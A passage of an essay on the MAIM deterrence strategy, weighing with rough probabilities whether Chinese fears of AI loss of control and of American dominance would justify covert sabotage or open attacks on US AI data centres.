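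Beijing has therefore publicly expressed only one of the two fears that MAIM relies on, the fear of losing control of AI. If it didn't also fear American domination, d would be zero. With b at 50% and c at 20%, p would then be 10%, enough in the earlier example to justify covert sabotage but not an open cyberattack. Beijing would have the same fear about China's own labs, which gives it a reason to negotiate as well as to attack.

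A party journal is a poor guide to what China's military and intelligence services think, and they wouldn't publish plans to attack American data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts understand the strategic importance of AI as well as American ones do. Those analysts can also read Amodei's hopes for an "eternal 1991" and Bessent's warnings about China pulling ahead. A Chinese planner who took these statements seriously would have good reason to raise both b and d.
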